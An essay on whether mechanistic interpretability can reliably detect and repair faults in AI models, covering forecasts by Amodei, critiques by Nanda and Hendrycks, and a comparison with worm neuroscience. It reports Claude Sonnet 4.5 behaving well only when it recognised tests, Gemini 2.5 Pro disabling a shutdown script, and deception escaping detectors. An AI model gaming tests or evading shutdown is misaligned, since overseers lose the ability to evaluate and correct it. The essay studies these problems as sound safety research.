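Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more modest forecast in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that within five to ten years, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

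Amodei compares interpretability to medical scanning. Developers would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, use training to correct them, and scan again. His forecast therefore relies on interpretability mainly for detection. He also hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safety training. That would be much harder, because developers would have to predict how the model responds to inputs nobody has tried.

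When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so these features covered perhaps 3% of them. One group at Anthropic also deliberately gave a model a fault and had several other teams look for it. More than one team found it, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability. However, the teams already knew the model had a fault, while a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is one.

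Amodei does not assume that a complete map would be enough. Even if researchers knew every concept and circuit, he wrote, "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value." In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still warned that deceptive behaviour might go undetected as models grow. This suggests that shortly before Amodei's target date, developers could not reliably detect most problems.

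### The case for a complete account

The main argument for mapping a whole model is that a partial map may miss the part that matters. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model with 100 billion weights, 100 million weights would remain unexplained. The circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model needed only nine connections, so the unexplained weights could easily contain something harmful.

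A commenter on Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that researchers could build a new model from the 99.9% of an existing model that they understood and leave out the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. A rebuilt model might also carry over hidden mechanisms, because the exact activity level of a feature can contain information missing from its label.

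It is also unclear what would count as a complete description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses carving networks "at their joints", but Williams and colleagues doubt that any single division is correct. For example, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results.

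### Nanda's doubts about detection

Neel Nanda, who worked on the network that adds on a circle, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects this reasoning. He argues that it shows tests of behaviour are unreliable, but not that inspecting a model's internals is any better, since researchers who find no sign of deception may have overlooked it.

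Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he does not expect any foreseeable method to achieve this for a superintelligence. When a reader mentioned a simple deception detector that was 95–99% accurate, he replied that he would be shocked if such detectors gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations with new models.

He still wants developers to use interpretability, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal monitor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both, and a third independent method with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%. If every method misses the same models, 10% still get through. How much interpretability adds therefore depends on its accuracy and on how much its mistakes differ from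 those of other methods.

Nanda is not very confident about what future research might achieve. He says he cannot predict what would happen if huge numbers of advanced AI systems worked on interpretability.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical goals

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses practical safety problems and starts with the simplest methods that might solve them. It still regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several.

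The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better than other detectors on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error would disappear. Modern models are also harder to interpret because they write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a behaviour may depend on many runs of the network.

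Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, with an example. Standard tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood only a little of what was happening inside the model, but enough to expose a fault in the tests. However, it is hard to rule out that such a vector causes some of the misbehaviour itself.

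The DeepMind team solved another problem without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had caused the behaviour. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so demanding an early payoff may exclude the most important discoveries. The piece had already addressed this kind of argument by allowing curiosity-driven research, provided it eventually passes a practical test. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Other researchers have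 not given it up. Barez and colleagues list ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of the field's six current approaches.

### Hendrycks and the limits of short explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda and recommend spending less on the field and planning on the assumption that it will fail. They argue that researchers should study AI models at a high level, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

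Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a leading model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. They expect the explanation to lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against explaining one circuit, since a developer may need only that circuit to predict a particular mistake.

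Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the practical benefits of years of research "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. But "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Even the disappointed DeepMind team credits interpretability with discovering unexpected abilities in models and helping to explain some of their misbehaviour.

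Their alternative is representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model. This does not require a neuron-by-neuron account, but steering with these patterns can fail on some inputs and have side effects. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because a mechanism can consist of large parts as well as small ones.

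### How readable individual neurons are

Recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than much of this debate assumes. Amodei gave a more pessimistic picture when he recalled that most neurons in Anthropic's early language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron that signals French text when positive and computer code when negative would have one job in each direction. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts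 in different texts.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam also says the MLP layers are already fairly easy to analyse. But he expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the vectors that pass between layers. In vision models, for instance, the concept of a rabbit takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Cammarata and Balsam work for the same company, so Anthropic's result is more independent support than Balsam's account.

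If these findings hold for other models, they will make it easier to list a network's parts, but explaining how the parts work together would remain difficult. If each neuron has a 90% chance of having a clear main function, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten neurons in a circuit have one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A neuron with a clear main function may also have minor ones, so editing it could cause side effects. Individual weights are even harder to interpret, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found simple rules for very few of them in ordinary language models.

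Progress in interpreting neurons has not yet led to dependable control. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Interpretability might help explain this problem, which remains unsolved.

### How far the comparison with the worm holds

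Several people have compared interpretability with neuroscience. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field because it is much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. A commenter on Nanda's essay who had worked in neuroscience was less optimistic. The commenter thought many interpretability researchers assume easier recordings and experiments would have solved neuroscience, but argued that its fundamental problems would have remained.

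One of Wentworth's critics did not expect that someone with a complete map of an adult's brain, and the ability to edit it, could easily redirect the person's search process. Wentworth thought this would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed out that people already take on very varied tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But an employer gets someone to do this by asking, which is more like prompting a model than editing its internals.

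The largest difference between the nematode and an artificial network is in the data available. Worm simulations relied on guesses for the equivalent of a network's weights, which a developer has exactly. Simon and colleagues add that researchers can also record every step of a network's training. The failure of the worm simulations is therefore little reason to doubt that a full description of a language model would predict its behaviour.

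Experiments on networks are also far quicker than experiments on worms. A computer that runs a small model 1,000 times a second can make a million interventions in 17 minutes, whereas a million light pulses in worms would take about a year. The computer can also repeat each run under identical conditions.

Artificial networks also have gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect a chosen output. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights, 2 and 3, to give 6. The gradient is 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. A computer can calculate the gradients for billions of weights at once, while an experimenter would have to alter the worm's connections one at a time. But gradients are accurate only for small changes. If both weights rise by 10, the estimate from the gradients is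 6 + 30 + 20 = 56, but the true output is 12 × 13 = 156.

AI systems can also do much of the analysis, whereas the early worm projects had no comparable help. At one minute per feature, a person would need 57 years without a break to label the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic uses an AI system for the labelling, and the DeepMind team reports that AI agents can now carry out some investigations from start to finish.

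Other parts of the comparison hold up better. Two teams with complete data still disagreed about how small networks combine permutations, so a map of a network is different from an explanation of it. Context also matters in both cases. Some of the worm's neurons represent different aspects of behaviour depending on the worm's state. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers used another collection of texts.

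Behaviour outside the tested conditions is a problem for both worms and language models, and may be worse for language models. A worm's brain activity is different when an experimenter immobilises it than when it crawls, but a worm cannot recognise a test and behave well because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could. Language models also change more quickly than worms. One commenter worried that if models keep learning after release, any map of them would soon be outdated. Nanda replied that developers could afford to update the maps, since continual training would itself be expensive.

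### Detecting faults, repairing them and setting goals

To detect a fault, developers need an internal signal that reliably accompanies it, but the signal does not have to cause the fault. The worm's PVM neuron, for example, could serve as a touch detector. The failure to simulate the worm is therefore almost no evidence against Amodei's forecast. The fact that the worm's neurons change roles is more relevant, because a detector that works in one context may fail in another.

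Detection is even harder when faults are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a detector catches 99% of the deceptive conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 would be correct, so developers would need a second method to check the alarms.

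Repairing a network also requires an intervention that works without causing new problems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them. Research on the worm's touch circuit is encouraging because it gave researchers control of one reflex without simulating the whole animal. However, the worm's neurons are so densely connected that changing one could have side effects almost anywhere.

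Knowing about a model's internals can help researchers repair it when they cannot fix the training data. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue. The researchers stopped the model from relying on such cues by removing the matching concepts from its internal activity during training. They had to recognise the unwanted concepts but did not need a complete account of the model.

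Setting a goal requires much more, and the worm experiments hardly test whether it can be done. Li's reinforcement learning agents guided worms to chosen targets, but the targets were in the agents' program, not in the worms, which could still turn aside for food. Wentworth's proposal would require the model itself to pursue the new goal.

It would also require the model to have a clear enough internal concept of that goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a model's concepts of what people care about might exist but be very fuzzy. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update added that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not form them the same way. Even a complete description of a model would not determine which goal people ought to give it.

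### Why the worm cannot supply a timetable

The fact that 40 years with the worm's wiring were not enough is weak evidence that a language model with billions of weights will take far longer, because few people worked on simulating the worm and they lacked most of the necessary measurements. Difficulty also does not always increase with size. Shiu's model of the fruit fly has about 420 times as many neurons as the worm, yet it correctly predicted the effects of many interventions.

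Dalrymple and Kaufman both made forecasts about the worm in 2011 that proved too optimistic. Kaufman had allowed ten years, which is also Amodei's upper estimate. This is some reason to be wary of optimistic forecasts, but these were only two guesses about one animal, and Dalrymple gave up early.

Repeated tests on language models would be a better basis for a forecast. Researchers could plant faults in some models but not others, without telling the investigators which ones. If they counted the missed faults and false alarms each year, using new models and new kinds of fault, they could measure how quickly detection was improving. They would need separate tests to check whether repairs lasted and whether a new goal continued to guide the model in unfamiliar situations.
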